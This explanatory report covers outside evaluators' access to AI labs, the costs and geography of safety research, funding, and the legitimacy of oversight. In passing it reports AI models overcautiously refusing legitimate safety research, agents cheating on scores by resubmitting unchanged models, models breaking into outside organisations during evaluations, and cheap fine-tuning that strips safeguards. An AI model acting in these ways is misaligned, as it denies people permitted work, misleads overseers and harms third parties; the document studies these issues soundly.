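Anthropic started first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that a METR team had begun to get employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, though it can require the team to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic also works on narrower terms with SecureBio,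 a biosecurity non-profit, and Accenture, a consulting firm.

The first major product was METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

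The access produced information that outsiders could not have found, including evidence that a true public statement had left readers with the wrong impression. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and called a higher figure plausible. From the private data, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

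Readers still can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. That is much better than silent redaction, but the public now has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

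### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Assessor | Where it comes from | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Founded in London | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
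| METR | Berkeley, California | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward); monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce | United States | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
| Goodfire | San Francisco | Internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

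Access schemes that share a label can have quite different terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce staff, whom OpenAI has to approve, can study a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. They can't publish results about that internal model, though it may be the one the public most needs to know about. Transluce can publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

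Apollo has similar rights to explain its limits. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes these rights as an essential part of the agreement. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the detailed terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined.

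Goodfire differs from the others. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly refused. Its work may well make models safer, but helping OpenAI debug its training is not really checking OpenAI on the public's behalf.

Critics thought OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such arrangements yet, that assessors can ask to speak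 to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Von Arx is right that casual conversation is valuable, since outsiders don't know which documents to request until somebody mentions them. Still, the pilot lets outsiders examine a training run, which they could not do a year earlier. If METR and Apollo publish most of what they find, the pilot will have been worthwhile even without a Slack account.

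### A small and mostly American list

All the specialist groups embedded at either company come from the United States or Britain. Accenture has its headquarters in Dublin, but it is a global consulting firm with a large American business. Hugging Face, which has had early talks with Anthropic, has French founders and a big office in Paris but is headquartered in New York. The wider group of contracted testers is slightly more varied. OpenAI's 2025 list included Irregular, a security firm with Israeli roots.

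Companies chose these evaluators largely because they already knew them. Anthropic had worked with METR for at least a year before embedding it, and OpenAI had run joint studies with Apollo. Both evaluators had been publishing work on frontier models for years. A group in Seoul or São Paulo might have equally good researchers, but it can't build the same record without the same access.

Embedding also makes physical distance a problem, which it hardly is when researchers rent chips. A team has to spend weeks or months at a company's offices, usually in San Francisco. A group from abroad needs visas, enough money to pay Californian rents and staff who can leave home. American export law may also apply, as the directive of June 2026 showed.

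The same few organisations also advise governments. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, works with the British institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. This work makes METR a well-informed adviser, but if it overlooks a problem, several companies and regulators may overlook it too.

### The argument for model access parity

In mid-2026 some safety researchers began to argue that outsiders should have the same models as the developers' own staff, which they called model access parity. They wanted outsiders to have these models more for use in their work than for audits. If AI systems do a growing share of research, people with weaker models will fall behind, including those who work on safety, policy and oversight. The researchers listed five possible causes of a gap, from most to least worrying.

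The first problem is that a company may keep its best model for itself and selected partners, so outsiders can't use it at any price. This had just happened with Mythos, and the proponents thought it more likely than not that by the time the public could use AI systems better than human researchers, the developers would already have built stronger ones.

Deployment lag means the public gets a model months after company staff do. This mattered little when successive models were similar, but it would matter a great deal if progress sped up. The proponents illustrated this with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In one scenario for February 2029, AI makes software research inside a company 84 times faster. The speed-up is ninefold for outsiders whose model is three months older, and about threefold for those six months behind. These numbers are speculative, and the proponents expected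 them to overstate the gap because much outside work is not software research.

The other three causes are safeguards, cost and elicitation. Filters that block dangerous requests can also block legitimate research. High prices and rate limits can stop outsiders from running as many agents as a company does. Elicitation means getting the best performance from a model through fine-tuning and good tools, and company staff may be better at it. The proponents thought that philanthropists could cover the costs if developers charged no mark-up, and that a model tuned for a company's own tasks would work well enough for most others.

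#### Do refusals block safety work?

Several safety researchers complained about safeguards in response to the proponents, who had doubted that these were a big problem because they had not heard such complaints. One group working on AI control, which studies how to contain models that might be untrustworthy, had found cyber filters a serious obstacle even before Fable 5, whose filters blocked a broader range of the group's work. A strategy researcher reported frequent refusals on tasks that only involved reading and thinking about documents. Another person found Fable unusable for some work on how models are first trained, even with toy models.

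Others had no trouble. One researcher had used about two million tokens studying the internals of small models such as GPT-2 without a refusal, and suspected that the other person's long conversation had set off the filter. An attempt to reproduce the problem gave inconsistent results.

In a handful of anecdotes, researchers often couldn't tell why a filter had stopped them, and one person gave up on Fable for this work out of fear that it would quietly give worse answers. These anecdotes are too few to show how common refusals are. Evaluators face a more basic problem. A METR employee thought that permanent filters would badly damage METR's ability to measure how well a model does AI research. METR has not disclosed which version of Fable it can use, and Apollo had only the filtered version at the time of the debate.

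A policy analyst who uses a model as a research tool needs a strong one to query, while an alignment researcher who studies the model itself may prefer a weaker one that they can fine-tune and whose internals they can inspect. Equal access to query strong models would therefore not give the alignment researcher what Bucknall and Trager asked for.

The parity argument is about the gap in access between insiders and outsiders, with little attention to where the outsiders live. But non-release, its highest-ranked cause of that gap, has also depended most clearly on nationality. Cost would probably come next, because $1,000 is a minor expense for a laboratory in California but several months' income for many people in Kenya. Filters apply equally to everyone with an ordinary account.

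### What the EU's code requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a rule on outside access to companies' models. Signatories must give evaluation teams adequate access, including, where appropriate, access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. They must also consider the security risks of providing this access.

The code generally requires independent outside evaluators in addition to the developer's own staff. Outside evaluators qualify if they have relevant expertise and experience testing models, have adequate information security, and have agreed to protect confidential material. Location and nationality are not criteria, so a laboratory in Nairobi could qualify on paper as easily as one in Berkeley.

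A developer does not have to use outside evaluators if the new model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and finds nobody suitable. The second exception could keep the number of suitable evaluators small, because the best way to gain experience of testing frontier models is to have access to them.

After release, signatories also have to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access for further testing and publish the criteria for choosing them. This could help newcomers more than embedding does, because evaluators apply for access and don't need an office in San Francisco. But words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" give developers a lot of discretion. Apollo didn't have an unfiltered version of Fable, for instance, but this doesn't prove a breach, since Anthropic may have given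 that version to someone else. The AI Office would have to decide what counts as adequate.

### Reasons for a short list

Developers worry that outsiders will leak or lose what they receive. METR had two security incidents in the first half of 2026 (METR, 2026). In March, attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used up a substantial amount of credits. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. Neither incident exposed anything sensitive, but the theft of a key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been far more serious.

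A small organisation can have good security, but it takes effort. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. A university group with changing students and shared servers would find that hard to copy.

The second worry is misuse, including misbehaviour by the models. Giving more testers access creates more places where an agent might escape. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations in 2026, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* later described new practices for third-party evaluators alongside the company's own containment measures.

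Outside access also takes staff time, because company employees have to set up accounts, answer questions and review drafts, often in the last weeks before a launch. People at METR have argued, however, that developers' reluctance to share has limited outside evaluation more than a shortage of evaluators' time has.

Limiting access to a short list of outsiders is justified for some kinds of access but not for others. An embedded team needs desks, engineers' time and the company's trust, so a company can host only a few. API access to a model with fewer safeguards takes far fewer resources to provide, and the developer can log every request and cut off a user within seconds. Supporters of wider access argue that if outside users numbered a fifth of the employees with the same access, the total risk would not rise much. That holds only if outsiders are about as careful as employees, which is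 a reason to vet them individually rather than admit them by reputation.

Developers already offer special access to cybersecurity professionals, whose work is more obviously dangerous than most alignment research. They could offer the same to vetted safety researchers, and raise the limits as a group shows it can handle them. AVERI, an auditing organisation that OpenAI's former policy research head Miles Brundage started in January 2026, has proposed a related framework for audits. According to Mint Research, the framework has four levels of assurance, and credible audits depend on deep access.

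Factors other than security decided most of the access to Mythos in 2026, so a foreign research group might spend a year improving its security and still not meet the requirement that mattered. One safety group considering such improvements was also unsure whether renting chips in a European data centre instead of an American one would hurt its chances of getting access. If companies published their criteria, these groups would at least know what to prepare for. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in Tokyo, and a secure room there would let Japanese or Korean evaluators work on-site without moving to California.

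## Safety research on small budgets: open-weight models, donated compute and grants

A researcher who can't get onto a company's list of evaluators can still download an open-weight model and study it without asking permission. This is the basis of the strongest reply to the structural claim. If good safety research needs only a small model and a few hundred dollars, people can do it in Nairobi as well as in San Francisco, and unequal inputs can't explain why so little of it happens in Nairobi.

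The reply is right about the price of many experiments, but it is weaker on whether their results hold for frontier models, and it omits the cost of the researchers' time.

### Results from small models

The best recent evidence that small models are useful comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to look for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents worked on five open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

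For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read a shared survey of earlier research. Each agent proposed a method, wrote the code and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a chip similar to the H100 but with more memory. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see one another's results and kept trying for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the method.

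The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. If a model scores 0.5 before training and 0.8 afterwards, and a perfect score is 1, the method has achieved 60% of the possible improvement. Chen and Wen's team combined the scores with a geometric mean, which drops to zero if a method produces no improvement on one or more benchmarks.

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though these still had at most about 33 billion parameters. However, scores on a test of following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. The check for lost abilities could detect only bigger drops.

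An earlier Anthropic project used even smaller models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weak one, and a score of 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

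Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine AI agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. The agents' best idea also worked on maths and coding problems, while another of their ideas worked on maths but not on coding.

The researchers also tried one of the better ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied the idea badly, but they also found that the agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they were working with.

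Other findings carry over easily to closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples weakened the safeguards of both Llama 2, an open-weight model, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed one. The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. Such attacks make safeguards harder to keep in place, but they also help evaluators, who can remove the safeguards from their own copy of an open-weight model for almost nothing.

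Researchers therefore have to test whether a particular result carries over, and outsiders often can't. A team in São Paulo could have come up with the idea that failed on Sonnet 4, published it and never learned of the failure. The code for both Anthropic projects is public, so others can repeat the small-model experiments, but only Anthropic could run the test on its own production systems.

### A worked budget

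The table compares small projects with larger ones at $3 per GPU-hour, the same price used for the public computers. An H200 costs somewhat more to rent than an H100, so the figures for Chen's experiments are slightly low.

| Project | Model studied | Resources | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record internal states for 10,000 prompts | 7 billion parameters, open-weight | 0.1 GPU-hours | $0.30 |
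| Train and score one safety method | 2–7 billion, open-weight | 1 GPU-hour | $3 |
| Train and score 100 variants | 2–7 billion, open-weight | 100 GPU-hours | $300 |
| Five agents search for a method for 48 hours | 2–7 billion, open-weight | up to 480 GPU-hours and 240 agent-hours | up to $2,400 |
| The weak-to-strong project | 0.5 and 4 billion, open-weight | 800 agent-hours, plus GPUs | $18,000 |
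| Ten attempts at the British institute's main hacking test | Claude Mythos Preview | up to 1 billion tokens | $25,000–125,000 |
| Twelve agents search for a week | 32 or 72 billion, open-weight | about 16,100 GPU-hours and 2,000 agent-hours | $56,000 |

The first row covers collecting the data for probing, in which researchers look for patterns in a model's internal states. Running a model takes about two calculations per parameter for each token. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 10,000 prompts of 500 tokens each, that comes to 2 × 7 billion × 5 million, or 7 × 10¹⁶ calculations, which an H100 at a fifth of its peak speed finishes in about six minutes. Training a simple probe on the results takes little additional compute.

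The second row allows 30 minutes for training and 30 for scoring. The estimate for the 48-hour search assumes that each agent uses two GPUs the whole time, one for training and one for scoring, and adds $4 an hour per agent in API fees. Neither row includes fees for the models that grade some of the answers.

A master's student could therefore do a respectable fine-tuning and probing project for about $300. One frontier agent evaluation at the British institute's token limit costs at least 80 times as much. The reply to the structural claim is correct for small-model work in any country where researchers can pay a cloud provider a few hundred dollars.

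### What small and open models leave out

The best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones. Researchers cannot find out what an unreleased model can do by studying a downloaded one, which can at best help them decide what to look for.

Small models also can't be used to study failures that depend on abilities they lack. Researchers can't test whether a model would attack a network unprompted if it can't plan such an attack. Chen and colleagues left out any benchmark on which a model started with a score near zero, because the model might lack the skill. That was sensible, but it means the method can't be used on failures that appear only in more capable models. Chen and colleagues also expect some failures to appear only during agent work lasting days, which would make each experiment much slower and more expensive.

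Much of this research also depends on closed models. In the experiments on the ten failures, one Claude model proposed the methods, another checked the code, and a third ran and graded the conversations used to audit behaviour. A team elsewhere could replace all three with open-weight models, though probably with worse results. If it used Claude, it would be subject to Anthropic's prices, filters and list of supported countries, even though the model it was studying was free.

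*The Open-Weight Paradox* by Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, describes a similar shift. The price of running a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. Gomes accepts that cheap use of models is a real gain, but argues that countries which get it through foreign APIs trade dependence on chips for dependence on platforms.

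Gomes therefore opposes broad restrictions on open-weight models. He argues that restrictions would deprive poorer countries of one of their few ways to build their own AI capacity and push other users towards channels that are harder to monitor. However, people who are free to modify a model can also remove its safeguards. His alternative includes controls built into chips that could record or limit how the chips are used. Such controls might make open models safer, but they could also give chip makers and governments a new way to cut off researchers abroad.

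### When compute buys researchers

Until recently, a laboratory with more chips could run bigger experiments but still needed people to think of them. Now it can also get more research labour by spending money on compute to run AI agents.

Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in API fees. They asked 28 people with AI safety experience to propose methods for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. One idea could cost up to $1,200, more than the $960 in API fees for a full 48-hour search by five agents.

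The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. Picking the best of roughly 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' results.

These savings depend heavily on local wages. Many early-career researchers in Nigeria earn less than $200 a month, or about $1.25 an hour, so an agent costs more than three times as much per hour as a person. The agent may still be worth using if it works faster. But lower salaries have been one of the few cost advantages for research groups in poorer countries, and this advantage will shrink as agents, which cost much the same everywhere, do more of the work.

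More compute also lets a laboratory take on larger problems. In two further experiments, Chen and colleagues gave 12 agents eight H100s each for seven days. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Both models improved on all ten. Excluding the chips used for scoring, each experiment used about 16,100 GPU-hours, more than a British Gateway award of 10,000 hours would cover.

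The extra time didn't always help. On the larger model, the agents found their best method about 80 hours before the end, and 112 later attempts produced nothing better. The smaller searches also made much of their progress early. A group with little money could stop after a day and still get a good part of the gain, at least on problems like these.

To run the study's last experiment, an outside group would have needed access to an unfinished Anthropic model as well as compute. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5, working as an agent, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of the company's alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 sets of training data, the best of which had about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the released version.

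#### The people agents still need

Agents can do this kind of research only if someone gives them a good way to measure success. When Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on just one test of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in a document or web page), the team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same failure, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−12%). Wen and colleagues think designing good evaluations is becoming the main bottleneck.

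That could help researchers outside the main centres. The Kenyan team that wrote fraud tasks for the international network was doing this kind of work, which took local knowledge and few chips. Expert advice on methods may matter less than it used to. In the study of ten failures, agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. In the weak-to-strong project, though, agents progressed faster when each had a different starting direction.

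Someone also has to check the agents' work. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope that it would score higher by chance. Another group found that each run of its automated alignment research produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, and that researchers who looked through the logs often drew the wrong conclusions.

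*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that relying on automated research could lead people to believe a dangerously misaligned system is safe, even if the AI agents doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it. This worry applies mainly to questions without a clear score, where people have to judge whether an argument is sound. A group with plenty of compute but few experienced researchers would be especially prone to such errors.

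### Why cheap experiments are not enough

If a useful experiment costs $300, the price of GPU time doesn't explain the shortage of safety research in much of Africa. In early 2025, the American think tank Brookings published an essay describing several problems that cheap models don't solve, including unreliable electricity, visa rules that keep researchers away from conferences, and a lack of funders interested in safety. About half of people in sub-Saharan Africa had electricity in 2022, and countries in the region averaged 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America.

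The essay also makes the same argument about dependence on foreign companies as Grace Chege of the ILINA Program. Sienka Dounia, an African alignment researcher interviewed for the essay, described meeting scepticism when asking for access to models. The argument about dependence is strong for APIs and future models but weaker for open-weight models already released, because a developer can't take back a downloaded copy.

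Brookings suggests that African researchers specialise in tests that developers need but can't easily run themselves, such as tests in African languages, and offer that expertise in return for access. It also suggests pooling computers across institutions and explaining to development funders how unsafe AI could damage the health and education projects they already support.

A neuroscientist who taught computing and machine learning courses in Malawi and Nigeria in 2025 and 2026 reports that the students had good research questions but little money, time or knowledge of what current AI tools could do. Most were life scientists, ranging from undergraduates to lecturers. Subscriptions to closed models cost too much for them. Open-weight models were free, but the students' old laptops couldn't run them.

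At one workshop, the teacher's laptop crashed during a demonstration of a standard program for tracking animals in video. The next time, the teacher used an AI model to write a much simpler script that ran on the students' machines. By the end, students were using it to answer their own questions. In Malawi, after a year of mentoring, former students taught the whole course themselves.

This is one person's experience, and the teacher runs an organisation that offers such courses. Biology students who have never programmed are also far from publishing alignment research. Still, the story shows why donated chips could go unused, and it partly supports both sides of the argument about structural concentration. The lack of training and mentors fits the talent explanation, while salaries too low to leave time for research are a shortage of money, one of the three inputs.

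### Donated compute

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, runs a free computing cluster for safety research with 256 A100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. Running non-stop, the chips would supply about 2.2 million GPU-hours a year, nearly 5% of Isambard-AI's maximum.

Few new researchers can get access. As of September 2025, the center was accepting outside applications only from people who already had a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropic organisation, so an independent researcher in Lagos would have to win one of those grants before applying for compute. The center's separate application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, states that it is closed and that limited capacity had made the scheme "primarily for professors".

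The center names 16 of the academics it supports. Twelve work at American universities, and the others are in Britain, Germany, Switzerland and South Korea. The list is incomplete, so researchers in Africa, Latin America or South Asia may also have used the cluster. But the list suggests that choosing users by research topic favours people at universities already well known for that topic.

The cluster has supported both inexpensive and larger projects. In one inexpensive project, researchers spent a few hundred dollars to reduce Llama 2's refusal rate for harmful instructions to below 1%.

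Researchers given free compute may still be unable to afford the other services they need to use it. In an older forum discussion, *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?*, one participant described a Google scheme that gave researchers free time on its AI chips but did not cover other necessary cloud services. Many people left chip time worth more than $50,000 a month unused because they couldn't pay a cloud bill of less than $500. A small cash payment alongside the donated compute would have solved this.

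### Grants and where they go

Grants can pay for salaries as well as chips. The main British-led scheme is the Alignment Project, which opened its first funding call in 2025. According to the UK government's page *The Alignment Project*, it offers between £50,000 and £1 million for most projects, as well as computing time from Amazon Web Services and possible investment from venture capital funds.

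CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, put the total funding at over £15 million, plus up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits. At $3 per GPU-hour, the full credits would buy about 2.2 million GPU-hours, roughly what the Center for AI Safety's whole cluster provides in a year. Britain's AI Security Institute also offers successful applicants help from its experts, which may be as valuable as the computing power to a group with no experienced alignment researchers nearby.

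Canada's AI safety institute contributed up to $1 million through CIFAR, specifically for Canadian research. There is no known breakdown of the project's awards by country, so it is unclear how much of the other money went outside Britain.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has long been the largest private funder of AI safety work. Its latest funding call on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, was open to universities, non-profits, companies and independent researchers worldwide, according to Granted AI, a company that lists grants. The table compares this call with other recent programmes.

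| Programme | Total | Size of grants | Rules or preferences on location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (2025 call) | over £15 million, plus £5 million in cloud credits | £50,000 to £1 million | International; up to $1 million for Canadian research |
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | Unknown | Unknown | Worldwide |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | up to $10 million | up to $300,000 or $1 million | Worldwide |
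| Astralis Foundation | about $10 million | mostly $100,000 to $2 million | Work on middle powers |
| Foresight Institute | Unknown | $30,000 to $100,000 | Prefers people who work in person at its centres |

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* covers risks that arise when many AI agents from different developers interact. Researchers can simulate these interactions with small open models, so the topic should suit teams with little compute. Both independent researchers and institutions can apply.

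Astralis Foundation runs *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals on how middle powers can make AI safer, with Macroscopic Ventures. Subjects include independent evaluation, checking international agreements and training more people. The deadline was 23 October 2026, with final decisions due within about eight weeks.

Astralis's examples are Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the EU. None is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Astralis stresses that the list isn't fixed, so a good proposal about India or Brazil could succeed. But applicants there would first have to argue that their country counts. The call might reduce the dominance of the two major AI powers but leave the gap between rich and poor countries about as wide as it is now.

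A call open to applicants worldwide can also favour those who live near the funder's centres. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* gives strong priority to applicants who will work regularly at its centres or spend dedicated time there. This makes a $30,000 grant harder to use for someone with a family and a job in Accra, though there are good reasons to want grantees to meet.

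No breakdown of grants by country is known for any of the five programmes. The lists of grants that some funders publish could be used to start one, but the organisation receiving a grant and the researcher it supports may be from different countries. A grant to a non-profit in California may pay a researcher in Kenya, and a grant to a British university may pay for a visitor from India. The number of applications from each country would also be needed to tell whether a low share of grants means that few people applied or that funders turned them down.

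More money is available for related work in poorer countries. Granted AI's *AI Grants for the Global South* reports that a programme run by Canada's International Development Research Centre with the British government has more than C$100 million (roughly US$70 million) for responsible AI in lower-income countries. This is more than the Alignment Project, Cooperative AI and Astralis calls combined. The programme's recent grants were worth up to C$1 million each over three years.

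Most of that money is for subjects such as AI policy, the economic effects of AI and local computing capacity, and the amount that goes to safety testing is unknown. But a proposal to test whether health chatbots give dangerous advice in Kiswahili could plausibly fit both this programme and a safety fund. The project would need Kiswahili speakers, a few hundred dollars of GPU time, and salaries for the two or three years required to do the work properly.

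## What concentrated testing implies for the legitimacy of oversight

A few companies and governments test frontier models, and the results affect people all over the world. Someone in Nairobi or Jakarta might reasonably ask why they should accept those tests. More accurate tests would be only part of an answer, because it also matters who runs them and who can check them. Political theorists call these questions of legitimacy. They have mostly written about bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the European Union, but much of their work also applies to AI testing.

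### Theories of legitimacy

Buchanan and Keohane (2006) distinguish two senses of legitimacy in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. An institution is sociologically legitimate if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and normatively legitimate if it actually has that right. They write about normative legitimacy, which gives people a reason to follow an institution's rules even when they dislike a particular one.

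Bodies that test AI fit this definition awkwardly. The EU AI Office can fine a company, so it rules in some sense. The British institute makes no rules and can only publish what it finds. It needs the people affected to have good reason to rely on its work, which is a weaker requirement than a right to rule.

Buchanan and Keohane reject three simple standards for the legitimacy of global institutions. The consent of all states isn't enough, because many governments don't represent their own people. The consent of democratic states is better, but a poor democracy often can't refuse without serious harm to itself, as it would suffer by staying out of the WTO. Democracies also tend to neglect foreigners' interests. Global democracy isn't feasible, because the world has no shared political community or structure to support it.

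Their own standard still normally requires the consent of democratic states. The institution must also not persist in serious injustice, it must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed, and its conduct must match its stated aims and procedures. Outsiders must be able to get the information they need to judge whether it meets these conditions, and they must be able to challenge whom it answers to. An institution can meet these conditions to varying degrees, and it can be legitimate without being fully just.

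Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, instead divides democratic legitimacy into input legitimacy, which comes from government that responds to what people want, and output legitimacy, which comes from policies that solve their common problems. Neither fully makes up for a lack of the other. Scharpf adds that the more a policy interferes with people's important interests, the stronger the justification it needs.

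*Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2013) argues that legitimacy also depends on the process between input and output. Schmidt calls the quality of this process throughput legitimacy, which covers whether it is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation. A good process rarely persuades people to accept bad results or a lack of participation, but a corrupt or biased one can discredit even good results.

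Another body of work starts from the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to Roman law. It cites an influential 2007 article in which the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. The political scientist Robert Dahl had earlier called the principle very likely the best general one for deciding whom to include, but he also saw how far it could extend participation. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that Latin Americans should be allowed to take part in US elections.

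### The argument, step by step

The case against concentrated testing combines these ideas in five steps:

1. Safety tests shape which models developers release worldwide.
2. The people affected should have a say, or at least the means to check the results.
3. Checking the results takes compute, model access and money.
4. Only a few countries have these.
5. Oversight therefore lacks legitimacy for many of the people it covers.

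#### Do tests decide what developers release?

In *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma*, published in Modern Diplomacy, the Indonesian analyst Tuhu Nugraha argues that decisions to withhold AI models determine who gets time to prepare. The article's example is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview after internal tests of its hacking ability. Organisations with early access could fix their software, while everyone else had to wait without being able to measure the danger.

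Most tests have smaller effects, such as a change to a model's safeguards. Anthropic itself ran the decisive tests in the Mythos case, so the argument applies to developers at least as much as to state institutes.

Governments elsewhere can ban a model within their own borders, but a ban in Indonesia would not stop someone in another country from using the model to attack an Indonesian bank.

Tests can also harm outsiders directly. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on the incident by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, warns that a local failure could spread across national borders and that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. People can therefore have a stake in how a company runs its tests even if they never use its models.

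#### Do the people affected deserve a say?

Goodin's version of the all-affected principle would give nearly everyone on Earth a vote on every major model, which no institution could organise. It also raises a problem of fairness. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique of the idea, points out that if people's rights to participate depend on their interests, it is far from obvious that those rights should be equal. A hospital that relies on a model has more at stake than someone who has never heard of it, but it is unclear who would measure the difference.

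Fung and Gray describe more modest versions of the principle. In one, decision makers would have a duty to review how their choices affect outsiders. In another, when a decision harms people who had no influence over it, someone would investigate whether the process was at fault.

Buchanan and Keohane put more weight on information than on participation by everyone affected, which they do not require, at least for now. In their view, an institution that persistently refuses to give outsiders the information they need to judge it should be presumed illegitimate. They compare such an institution to someone selling a used car who won't let the buyer's mechanic look at it. The buyer may not know what is wrong but has good reason to suspect something.

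The means to check is therefore much easier to defend than a vote, but it still needs an argument about who must provide it. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", assigning a duty to an organisation just because it has the resources to fulfil it. Anthropic's ability to give a Kenyan institute access to a model does not prove that it should. A better argument is that a developer that sells a model in Kenya and assures Kenyans it is safe should let someone independent test that assurance. This argument is weaker for a model that the developer keeps to itself, unless the model could harm people outside the company.

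#### What does checking require?

Some checking takes only expertise. For example, a statistician anywhere can check the reasoning in the British institute's report on Mythos Preview. Repeating a test on a public model takes some money but often little compute. The Kiswahili part of the Network's second joint test, for example, would have cost about $20 to run.

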